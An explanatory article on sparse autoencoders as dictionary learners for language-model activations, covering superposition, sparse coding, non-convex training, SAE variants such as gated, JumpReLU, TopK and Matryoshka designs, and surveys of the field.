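# Sparse autoencoders as dictionary learners for language-model activations: how they work, what surveys report, and why training is a non-convex problem

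## Language-model activations and the idea of a learned dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents a language model's internal activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary learned from data. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, adopted SAEs in 2023 because neurons, the obvious units to study, are hard to interpret individually. The method adapts dictionary learning, an older technique from neuroscience and signal processing, and shares its main technical difficulty, which is that training can converge to solutions of very different quality.

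### Activations and neurons

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector x of d numbers for every token, called the activation. Much SAE work focuses on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Its width d is 512 in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, the small open models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) mainly studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

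In some layers, the model applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the vector separately. This makes the individual entries special, and researchers call them neurons. The residual stream has no such step. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could multiply a residual-stream vector by a random invertible matrix, undo the multiplication in the weights that follow, and get an identical model with quite different coordinates.

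Even where neurons exist, many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2023 study in which Gurnee and colleagues found examples in the early layers of the Pythia models. Single neurons in those layers distinguish a compound word from other word pairs that share a token with it, but they also fire on unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other combinations observed, so the information was present but spread over several neurons.

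### Superposition

Suppose that the model represents each property of the input, or feature, as a direction in activation space. With n features, unit directions f₁ to fₙ, and values a₁ to aₙ for how strongly each feature is present, the activation is

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ.

Most of the values are zero on any given token, because any particular feature is irrelevant to most text. The values can be complicated functions of the text, and only the step from values to activation is linear.

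A space with d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions. If the number of features, n, is larger than d, some feature directions must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up traces of others. Elhage and colleagues call this storage of more features than dimensions superposition. The overlaps can be slight, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. If superposition occurs, some neurons must be polysemantic, because there are fewer neurons than features.

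Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in two dimensions, which is small enough to check by hand. The feature directions, f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, 0.87) and f₃ = (−½, −0.87), are 120° apart, so any two have a dot product of −½. Each feature's value is the dot product of x with its direction, or zero if that dot product is negative. Replacing negative values with zero is called a ReLU.

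| Features present, each at strength 1 | Activation x | Dot products with f₁, f₂, f₃ | Values after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| f₁ and f₂ | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| f₁, f₂ and f₃ | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The decoder exactly recovers a feature that is active alone, whatever its strength. When two features are active together, it recovers each at half strength. All three together cancel, so no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features. The resulting error depends on p, the probability that a given feature is active. If the features are independent, two or more are active together on about 3 in 10,000 inputs at p = 0.01 and on half of all inputs at p = 0.5. Both neurons in this layer are polysemantic because the first coordinate changes with every feature and the second changes with f₂ and f₃.

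Networks can learn such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress synthetic features through a narrow layer and reconstruct them with a ReLU. With five features, two dimensions and dense data, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, because every overlap added to the error. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds no error as long as only one feature is active, as in the first row of the table.

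These results show that superposition can happen. It is less certain that superposition explains what people see in large language models, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes it as a hypothesis there. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it because they have other possible causes. If two features lie along perpendicular neuron axes and the pair is rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, even though the features are still perpendicular. Lecomte and colleagues, whom Shi and colleagues also cover, showed in 2024 that random initialization can leave several features on one neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained language model. Dictionary methods can also find readable features where there is no superposition, so their success does not prove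 that superposition is present.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The equation above assumes that features are directions. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and most work on SAEs takes it for granted. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that all features are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, while the weak version has many supporting cases but is hard to refute, because showing that one feature in one model is not linear doesn't rule out that others are.

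Whether a feature appears to be represented linearly can also depend on how one defines it. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes, which try to predict a property from the activation using a single linear map, distinguished black discs from white with only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for distinguishing the current player's discs from the opponent's reached 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms the researchers had not first considered.

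*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) divides the hypothesis differently, into the claims that a model stores features linearly and that later layers can read them linearly. Even if both claims hold, the number of features that fit can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so the hypothesis allows superposition on a large scale.

The best-known exceptions are features that need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. They count a feature as irreducibly multi-dimensional if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are independent or never occur together. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.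 To test whether the model uses the circle to answer, the researchers moved the activation in an early layer to another day's place on the circle. This shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation. The circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so it contradicts only the claim that each feature has a single direction.

Two dictionary columns, each a single direction, would span the plane of a continuous circle, but nearly every point on the circle would need both. Engels and colleagues argue that a penalty on the number of active latents (the SAE's hidden units, one per dictionary column) favors many columns instead, each covering a short arc.

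However, the weekday circle may not be continuous. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an early-layer activation of Llama-3.1-8B steadily around the circle and found that the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. Explicit clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, about as much as a phrase such as "very rainy" did, while neighboring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the weekdays are seven separate states, seven columns would represent them well enough. No single latent would then represent the calendar order, which would appear only in the angles between columns.

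### Dictionary learning and sparse coding

If activations are sums of a few feature directions, the natural project is to recover those directions from activations alone. Write a candidate set of m directions as the columns of a matrix D, the dictionary, and let the code z hold the m coefficients for one activation. Dictionary learning looks for a D, and a z for every activation, such that

x ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero.

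Both D and z are unknown. The researcher chooses m, usually well above d, without knowing the true number of features n. The columns of D normally have unit length, because otherwise one could double a column and halve its coefficients, making the code look smaller without changing the reconstruction.

Sparse coding is the easier half of this problem because D is given and only z must be found. It still requires a preference for sparse codes, since many codes can produce the same activation. In the three-feature example the directions sum to zero, so the activation (1, 0) equals f₁, but also 1.5f₁ + 0.5f₂ + 0.5f₃ and infinitely many other combinations. The sparsest is the one that generated it. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard in general (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006, *K-SVD*), so practical methods approximate it. Some choose columns of D greedily, one at a time. Basis pursuit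 minimizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, known as the ℓ1 norm, instead of the number of non-zero coefficients. Such methods recover the true code when it is sparse enough and the dictionary is suitable. According to Shi and colleagues, about k log(n/k) dimensions suffice when k of n features are active, whereas decoding every such combination with a single fixed linear map requires a width that grows nearly as k².

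In the same example, when p is small, most of the non-zero activations lie on three spokes leaving the origin. Learning D means finding these spokes, whereas sparse coding takes them as given and identifies which one a point is on. Principal component analysis, the standard way to extract directions from data, cannot find the spokes because it returns at most two directions here, at right angles. If the three features are independent and equally distributed, the data also vary equally in every direction, so the choice of axes is arbitrary.

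### From image patches to language models

The idea entered neuroscience through the study of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field wanted to know why cells in the visual cortex respond to small, oriented edges. They modeled 16×16-pixel patches of natural scenes as weighted sums of 192 learned patterns, and minimized the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many coefficients. For each patch, the algorithm first found the coefficients, then adjusted the patterns slightly. After some 400,000 presentations, most patterns had become localized, oriented edges much like those the cells respond to. The algorithm also recovered the known components of artificial images from random starting points. A year later, Olshausen and Field's *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997)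 focused on dictionaries with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, which is the case that matters for superposition.

K-SVD, introduced by Aharon and colleagues, made the alternation faster. It generalizes K-means clustering, which can be seen as an extreme form of sparse coding in which each data point uses exactly one column, with coefficient one. K-SVD allows several columns per point. It can use any sparse-coding method to find the codes, and then updates the columns together with the coefficients that use them.

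Researchers later applied sparse coding to language. In 2018, Arora and colleagues used it to split the vectors of ambiguous words into their senses, and in 2021 Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a language model's residual stream, at all layers at once. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a report on Claude 3 Sonnet, the toy models of 2022 and growing frustration with polysemantic neurons led to a concerted effort on dictionary learning. Sharkey and colleagues showed that an autoencoder with an ℓ1 penalty could recover features planted in synthetic data. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, and separately Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, trained such autoencoders on real language models.

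Olshausen and Field ran a new optimization to find the code z for each image, while an SAE computes z in one pass, using an encoder matrix E followed by a ReLU. Cunningham and colleagues found latents that fired only on apostrophes, whereas the residual-stream coordinate most associated with apostrophes mixed several kinds of information. One latent fired on only some apostrophes, and others fired on those in "don't" or "I'll". The SAE directions scored higher than principal components on an automated measure of interpretability, but the advantage had almost vanished by the final layer.

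### Convex functions, local minima and global minima

Dictionary learning is an optimization problem in which the goal is to choose numbers that make a loss as small as possible. How far the result can be trusted depends on the shape of that loss. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. This is true of a bowl but not of a landscape with two valleys. A local minimum is a point where no small move lowers the function's value, and a global minimum is a point where the value is the lowest anywhere.

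If an activation is exactly f₁, the dictionary contains only f₁, and the penalty is 0.2 per unit of |z|, where z is the coefficient on f₁, then the loss is (1 − z)² + 0.2|z|. This function is convex, with a slight kink at zero and its minimum at z = 0.9. Gradient descent with small enough steps converges to this minimum from any starting point.

If the penalty is instead a flat 0.2 whenever z is not zero, which is closer to what sparsity means, the lowest point moves to z = 1, the correct value, with a loss of 0.2. But z = 0 also becomes a local minimum, with a loss of 1, because for any z between 0 and about 0.1 the penalty is larger than the reduction in error. A search that starts at z = 0 and takes only small steps that lower the loss stays there. A local minimum like this, whose loss is higher than that of the global minimum, is called spurious. Aharon and colleagues warn that in sparse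 coding, too, penalties that approximate the number of nonzero entries more closely than the ℓ1 norm does are non-convex, and their local minima can mislead the search.

Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum. Suppose u were a local minimum and the function had a lower value at v. The graph of a convex function never rises above the straight line joining two of its points, and the line from u to v slopes downward. Points between u and v, however close to u, would therefore have lower values than u, so u could not be a local minimum.

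This is why the solution to a convex problem is easier to trust. Once no small step lowers the loss, the search has reached the lowest possible loss. A second run from a different start will reach the same loss, though perhaps at a different point if the minimum is flat. Any remaining error must come from the data or the loss itself, as with the coefficient of 0.9 that should have been 1. On a non-convex loss, the error may also come from the search. Sparse coding with an ℓ1 penalty is convex in z, but dictionary learning, which has to find D and z together, is non-convex.

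## How a sparse autoencoder is built and trained

An SAE computes each code z with an encoder instead of searching for it, so training only has to adjust the weights of a two-layer network. Ordinary gradient methods can do this on billions of activations.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried several classical dictionary-learning methods before settling on the SAE, partly because of scale. They also worried that the classical methods were too strong, because a long search for the best code might extract features that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder has much the same form as one of the model's own layers, so it should have a similar ability to separate features.

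### One training step

The language model stays fixed throughout. Researchers run text through it and record the activation at one chosen location for every token. They usually rescale the activations before training the autoencoder, because the right strength for the sparsity penalty depends on their size. *Scaling Monosemanticity* multiplies all activations by one constant so that their average squared length equals d. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) instead scales each activation to length one.

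Each training step uses a batch of activations, typically a few thousand. For each activation, the encoder computes one number per latent, the pre-activation:

u = E(x − b) + c.

The encoder matrix E has m rows, and row i is the direction that latent i detects. The vector b is a learned offset that centers the data. The vector c holds one bias per latent, and a negative bias means that x must match the row by some margin before the latent turns on. A sparsity rule then converts u into the code z. In the original design this rule is the ReLU. The decoder rebuilds the activation as

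x̂ = Dz + b,

and the loss, averaged over the batch, is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the ℓ1 penalty, which equals the sum of the latent values because none of them is negative. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much error to accept in exchange for a sparser code. Backpropagation computes how L changes with each entry of E, D, b and c, and an optimizer moves every entry slightly in the direction that lowers L. Most SAE work uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter.

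Cunningham and colleagues also tied the two matrices by making E the transpose of D. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be close to the direction that adds it to the reconstruction, and tying halves the memory needed. Tying did not hurt performance on the residual stream, but it sometimes did on activations from the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that contains the neurons. Most later SAEs learn E and D separately.

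### A worked example

Take activations with two dimensions and a dictionary of four unit-length columns:

D₁ = (1, 0), D₂ = (0, 1), D₃ = (0.6, 0.8), D₄ = (−1, 0).

Let E start as the transpose of D, with b = 0, every bias in c equal to −1, and λ = 0.1. The activation x = (1.2, 1.6) equals 2D₃, so the ideal code is (0, 0, 2, 0).

The dot products of x with the four encoder rows are 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 and −1.2. Adding the bias gives 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and −2.2, and the ReLU turns these into the code z = (0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 0). The decoder outputs

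x̂ = 0.2D₁ + 0.6D₂ + 1.0D₃ = (0.8, 1.4).

The error is x − x̂ = (0.4, 0.2), with squared length 0.20. The penalty is 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, so L = 0.38.

The slope of the loss with respect to an active latent's value zᵢ is λ − 2Dᵢ·(x − x̂). For the first three latents, the slopes are −0.7, −0.3 and −0.7, so raising any of their values would lower the loss. Gradient descent therefore raises the three biases and shifts the three encoder rows toward x. It also shifts each active decoder column toward the error x − x̂, in proportion to the latent's value. After one plain gradient step of size 0.01, with the columns rescaled to unit length, the loss on this activation is about 0.33.

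The step strengthened latents 1 and 2, which should be off. The penalty starts to correct this only when the error is small. The penalty is 2.8λ for writing x as 1.2D₁ + 1.6D₂ but 2λ for writing it as 2D₃, so using latent 3 alone eventually gives a lower loss. Latent 4 received no update because its value is zero and small changes to its row, bias or column don't change the loss.

### Shrinkage and the length of decoder columns

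The ℓ1 penalty charges for the size of latent values as well as for how many there are. If one latent with a unit-length column has to represent a feature of strength a, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, and setting its slope to zero gives

z = a − λ/2.

The best value is too low by λ/2, so the earlier example with λ = 0.2 gave 0.9 instead of 1. Features weaker than λ/2 are set to zero. This bias is called shrinkage.

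In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) measured this shrinkage in trained SAEs by finding the single factor that best rescaled the reconstructions. ReLU SAEs consistently produced reconstructions that were too small, and the bias grew with λ. Gao and colleagues kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and refitted only the non-zero values. The values rose on average in ReLU SAEs, as the formula predicts.

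Correcting the shrunken values afterward only partly fixes the problem. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a ReLU SAE's directions and learned a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but improved reconstruction only a little. Most of the advantage of their alternative design came from learning better directions, so the penalty had also distorted the dictionary.

The same penalty is the reason for controlling the length of decoder columns. Without a limit, training could keep lengthening the columns and shrinking the latent values to match, which would remove almost the entire penalty without making the code any sparser. Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues prevented it by keeping every column at unit length. *Scaling Monosemanticity* instead uses the penalty

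λ(z₁‖D₁‖ + … + zₘ‖Dₘ‖),

which stays the same under such rescaling, so the columns can have any length.

### Gated and JumpReLU SAEs

In a ReLU encoder, the bias determines both whether a latent is on and how large its value is. The table applies different sparsity rules to the dot products from the worked example, (1.2, 1.6, 2.0, −1.2), without further training.

| Rule | Code z | Reconstruction | Squared error |
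|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, bias 0 | 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 0 | (2.4, 3.2) | 4.00 |
| ReLU, bias −1 | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 0 | (0.8, 1.4) | 0.20 |
| ReLU, bias −1.6 | 0, 0, 0.4, 0 | (0.24, 0.32) | 2.56 |
| Keep values above 1.8 unchanged (gated, JumpReLU) | 0, 0, 2.0, 0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 |
| Keep the largest value (TopK, k = 1) | 0, 0, 2.0, 0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 |
| Keep the two largest values (TopK, k = 2) | 0, 1.6, 2.0, 0 | (1.2, 3.2) | 2.56 |

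A bias negative enough to set the two unwanted latents to zero also reduces the correct one from 2.0 to 0.4. Training could compensate by making the third encoder row five times as long and its bias −8, which gives the right value for a feature of strength 2. But a feature of strength 2.2 would then produce a value of 3. A threshold that sets smaller values to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged avoids this problem.

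Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues built such a threshold into the gated SAE. It computes two versions of the pre-activations from the same encoder rows, with different biases and scales. The first, u_gate, determines which latents are on, and the second determines their values. The on/off decision is a step function, which has no useful gradient, so the researchers applied the penalty to the positive part of u_gate and added a third term to the loss:

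L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(u_gate)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_gate‖².

Here x̂_gate is a second reconstruction of x, made from ReLU(u_gate), and it forces the gate to respond to features that help rebuild x. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the penalty cannot distort the dictionary through this second reconstruction. Performance fell when the researchers unfroze the copy.

"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" tested gated SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Shrinkage disappeared, and at many locations in the models, gated SAEs needed half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs to preserve the language model's performance equally well. The extra loss term adds 50% to the compute for each update, so the comparison gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents. Raters who did not know which kind of SAE a latent came from found the two kinds about equally interpretable.

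JumpReLU SAEs get the same effect with less machinery. Each latent has one learned threshold θᵢ, and zᵢ equals uᵢ when uᵢ is above θᵢ and zero otherwise. A gated SAE with shared encoder rows is mathematically equivalent to this. The main change is in the loss, where Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, penalized the number of active latents directly:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀.

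The difficulty is learning the thresholds. For a single activation, a tiny change in θᵢ almost never switches a latent on or off, so the gradient is zero. Averaged over many activations, though, the loss does change smoothly, because raising θᵢ switches off a few that were just above it. The slope of the average loss is

ρᵢ(θᵢ) × (Aᵢ − λ),

where ρᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold and Aᵢ is the average increase in squared error when latent i, sitting right at its threshold, switches off. If its weakest activations reduce the error by less than λ, the threshold rises and removes them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated this slope from the activations that fell within a narrow window around the threshold, a technique known as a straight-through estimator. The penalty sends no gradient to E or D, which learn only from the reconstruction error.

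On Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 latents, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than gated SAEs at every level of sparsity tested, and at least as well as TopK SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs also had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

### TopK and BatchTopK SAEs

With any penalty, researchers have to use trial and error to find the λ that gives the desired L0. Gao and colleagues avoided this by keeping the k largest pre-activations and setting the rest to zero. The loss then has no sparsity penalty and is ‖x − x̂‖² plus a small auxiliary term for latents that have stopped firing. Refitting the non-zero values of a trained TopK SAE did not raise them on average, which confirms that removing the penalty removes shrinkage.

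TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs with the same L0, and their advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. Their latents also seem to fire less often on irrelevant inputs. Gao and colleagues automatically generated simple text patterns to explain latents in GPT-2 small. The share of a latent's activity that these patterns accounted for was over 1.5 times as large in TopK SAEs as in ReLU SAEs, with only slightly lower precision.

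The drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, however much information its activation contains. In the last row of the table, k = 2 forces a second latent onto an activation that needs only one. A trained encoder would reduce the resulting error, but it would still have to use a second latent. TopK SAEs also adapt to the k used in training. Allowing slightly more latents afterward improves the reconstruction, but allowing many more makes it considerably worse.

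In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) kept the TopK loss but applied the limit to the whole batch. For B activations, BatchTopK keeps the B × k largest values wherever they occur, so some tokens get more than k latents and others fewer. Selecting values across the batch makes an activation's code depend on what else is in the batch. That would be awkward after training, so Bussmann and colleagues then switch to a fixed threshold, which is the average, over many batches, of the smallest value kept in each.

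In tests of BatchTopK, the number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80 per token. The start-of-text marker, whose activation contains little information, used very few. BatchTopK gave better reconstructions than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and better ones than JumpReLU on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, its reconstructions were closer to the original activations than JumpReLU's, but when put back into the language model, they harmed its predictions less than JumpReLU's only at the sparsest setting, k = 16. The main practical advantage of BatchTopK over JumpReLU is that one can set the average L0 in advance.

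The activation rule can be changed after training. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes an SAE for GPT-4o that was trained with TopK and then switched to JumpReLU. With TopK, finding one latent's value requires computing all the others to see whether it ranks in the top k, whereas JumpReLU only compares that latent with a threshold.

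### Matryoshka SAEs

The rules so far are all meant to improve reconstruction at a given L0. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could meet this goal perfectly and still reveal nothing about the structure of the activations, by giving every possible activation its own column and reconstructing it with one active latent. Real dictionaries have a milder version of this problem. As they grow, specific latents activate in place of general ones on some inputs, because using one latent instead of two makes the code sparser.

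Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed this by training several dictionaries nested inside one another. They choose sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m, and the loss adds up the errors from using only the first m₁ latents, only the first m₂, and so on:

L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂‖²,

where x̂ⱼ is the reconstruction from the first mⱼ latents. Suppose that an early latent represents female names and a later one represents only "Lily". In an ordinary SAE, the general latent can stop firing on "Lily" and leave it to the specific one. In a Matryoshka SAE the smaller dictionaries have no "Lily" latent, so they lose accuracy if the general latent stays silent.

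Bussmann and colleagues trained an SAE on Gemma 2 2B activations with 65,536 latents and nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, using BatchTopK to select the active latents. At an average of 40 active latents, its reconstructions explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. On a test using the first letters of words, the rate at which specific latents absorbed cases from general ones fell from 0.49 to 0.05. Training took about 50% longer. The SAE with worse reconstruction had better features by this measure, so reconstruction error alone is a poor way to choose between designs.

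*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nesting does not guarantee that an SAE will learn the same useful features in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

An ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct its input. Variants change the input, the target or both to study other questions, but otherwise keep the same encoder, code and decoder.

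A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(E x_in + c), x̂_out = Dz + b, L = ‖x_out − x̂_out‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

A transcoder imitates what the MLP computes, whereas an SAE describes what an activation contains. Transcoders are useful for tracing how one feature causes another, because an SAE feature usually depends on many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, tested transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, accurate and interpretable as SAEs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) explains that one can test a latent's effect by changing the code from z to z′ and adding D(z′ − z) to the MLP's real output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a cross-layer version that reads one MLP's input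 and helps predict the outputs of all later MLPs.

A crosscoder reads and reconstructs several layers at once through a shared code. If xˡ is the activation at layer l, then

z = ReLU(Σₗ Eˡxˡ + c) and x̂ˡ = Dˡz + bˡ.

A crosscoder's loss adds the reconstruction errors of all the layers, and its penalty weights each latent's value by the summed lengths of that latent's columns across layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* because a feature that persists through the residual stream would otherwise appear as a separate latent in every layer's SAE. On an 18-layer model, one crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, but it needed about twice the compute to reach a given loss. A latent's direction often drifted from layer to layer even while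 its column stayed long.

However, a latent with long columns in many layers may not combine information from all of them. *fmxcoders* introduces a measure of which layers drive a latent's value and finds that in standard crosscoders, on average, only one or two layers drive it, even though the column lengths are spread evenly.

The vectors can also come from different models. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* trains a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B to find features that fine-tuning added or removed. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies the method to snapshots of one model taken during training to track when features emerge.

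### Sizes of real dictionaries and dead latents

Dictionaries grew very quickly in the first year, and so did the amount of data used to train them. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations from a model with a single 512-neuron MLP, and Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for GPT-4. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a GPT-4o SAE trained on 136 billion tokens. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on text from a 10-billion-token sample.

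| Year | Source | Language model | Sparsity rule | Latents per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | ReLU with ℓ1 | 512 to 131,072 |
| 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Claude 3 Sonnet | ReLU with ℓ1 | 1, 4 and 34 million |
| 2024 | Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | TopK | 16 million |
| 2024 | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | JumpReLU | 131,000 |
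| 2025 | *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | GPT-4o | TopK | 2.1 million |
| 2026 | He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | JumpReLU | 16,000 and 65,000 |

Far fewer latents are active on each token. The number was under 300 for Claude 3 Sonnet, 64 for GPT-4o, and 80 or 160 for Qwen3-1.7B.

Developers of public releases have favored coverage over size. Gemma Scope provided SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 2 models in 2024, and Llama Scope did the same for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope followed. SAEs from He and colleagues cover the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Public transcoders for Qwen3 have 163,840 latents regardless of the language model's size, so larger models get fewer latents per dimension.

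Many latents in a dictionary may never fire, so the total number can be misleading. *Scaling Monosemanticity* counts a latent as dead if it does not fire on any token in a sample of 10 million, and Gao and colleagues use the same threshold. About 2% of latents were dead in the Claude dictionary with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working latents. If 300 of those were active on each token, the average working latent would fire once every 40,000 tokens, or about 250 times in the sample, so a latent that never fires in the sample is far less active than the average working latent.

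Latent 4 in the worked example shows how a latent can stay dead. While its value is zero, it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error or the penalty, so it can recover only if changes elsewhere in the SAE bring its pre-activation above zero. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent dictionary were dead.

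## What the surveys of sparse autoencoders cover and conclude

Two surveys focus on SAEs for language models. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain the method and describe its uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (natural language processing), Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) examine how much the published results prove, and conclude that studies which seem to disagree about SAEs have often tested different claims.

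### A guide to the method, and broader surveys

Shu and colleagues divide the subject into four parts. The first is the technical framework, which includes the basic architecture, improved designs and training strategies. The second is how to explain what a latent means. Input-based methods explain a latent by the text that activates it, and output-based methods by its effect on the model's output. The two can give different answers for the same latent. For example, if a latent fires on opening brackets and makes closing brackets more likely, its input-based label would be "opening brackets" and its output-based label "closing brackets".

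The third part covers evaluation. Structural metrics, such as reconstruction error and L0, assess the autoencoder itself, while functional metrics assess whether its latents are meaningful and usable. The fourth part covers applications to understanding and changing a model's behavior.

Shu and colleagues consider SAEs promising because they can separate a model's superimposed features into more interpretable parts. This view depends on the features being in superposition and on SAEs separating them, and neither is settled for large language models.

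Other surveys cover SAEs as one tool among several. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two from 2026. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, by Mueller and colleagues, organizes interpretability research by causal mediators, the internal units through which an input affects the output, and by the methods for finding them. Candidate mediators include SAE latents, neurons and attention heads. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, by Zhang and colleagues, is more practical. It connects finding and editing internal components, including SAE features, to improvements in a model's alignment, capability and efficiency, and includes checks for unintended effects.

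### How Lamsiyah and colleagues chose and coded 138 studies

Lamsiyah and colleagues searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational-linguistics papers, up to October 12, 2026. They collected 199 records, merged five pairs of duplicate or overlapping versions, and kept 138 of the remaining 194 after checking their scope and sources. One of these studies dates from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026. Each study is dated by the latest version used, so a 2024 preprint published at a conference in 2025 counts as 2025.

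They coded each study on three facets: dictionary design (how the study obtained its features), feature operation (what it did with them) and language task (what it was trying to achieve). A study can have several codes on each facet. They also recorded details such as the model, the layer, the training labels and how the researchers selected features, because any of these might explain conflicting results.

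Studies of language identity show why the third facet is needed. A multilingual model's activations carry information about a text's language. One group strengthened this information to make a model answer in a chosen language. Another removed it from text embeddings, the vectors that represent whole passages, so that a search would match documents by meaning regardless of language. Both projects are multilingual applications of SAEs, but the language information that the first relies on interferes with the second.

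The table shows how often each kind of dictionary design occurred with each operation.

| Dictionary design | Describe features | Predict or diagnose | Trace dependencies | Edit or build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dictionary, or a comparison of dictionaries | 64 | 18 | 7 | 55 |
| New sparsity rule or treatment of latent values | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New geometry, grouping or hierarchy | 22 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
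| New data coverage or training objective | 10 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| New way to compute codes, choose sites or share parameters | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Transcoder or another alternative to an SAE | 9 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

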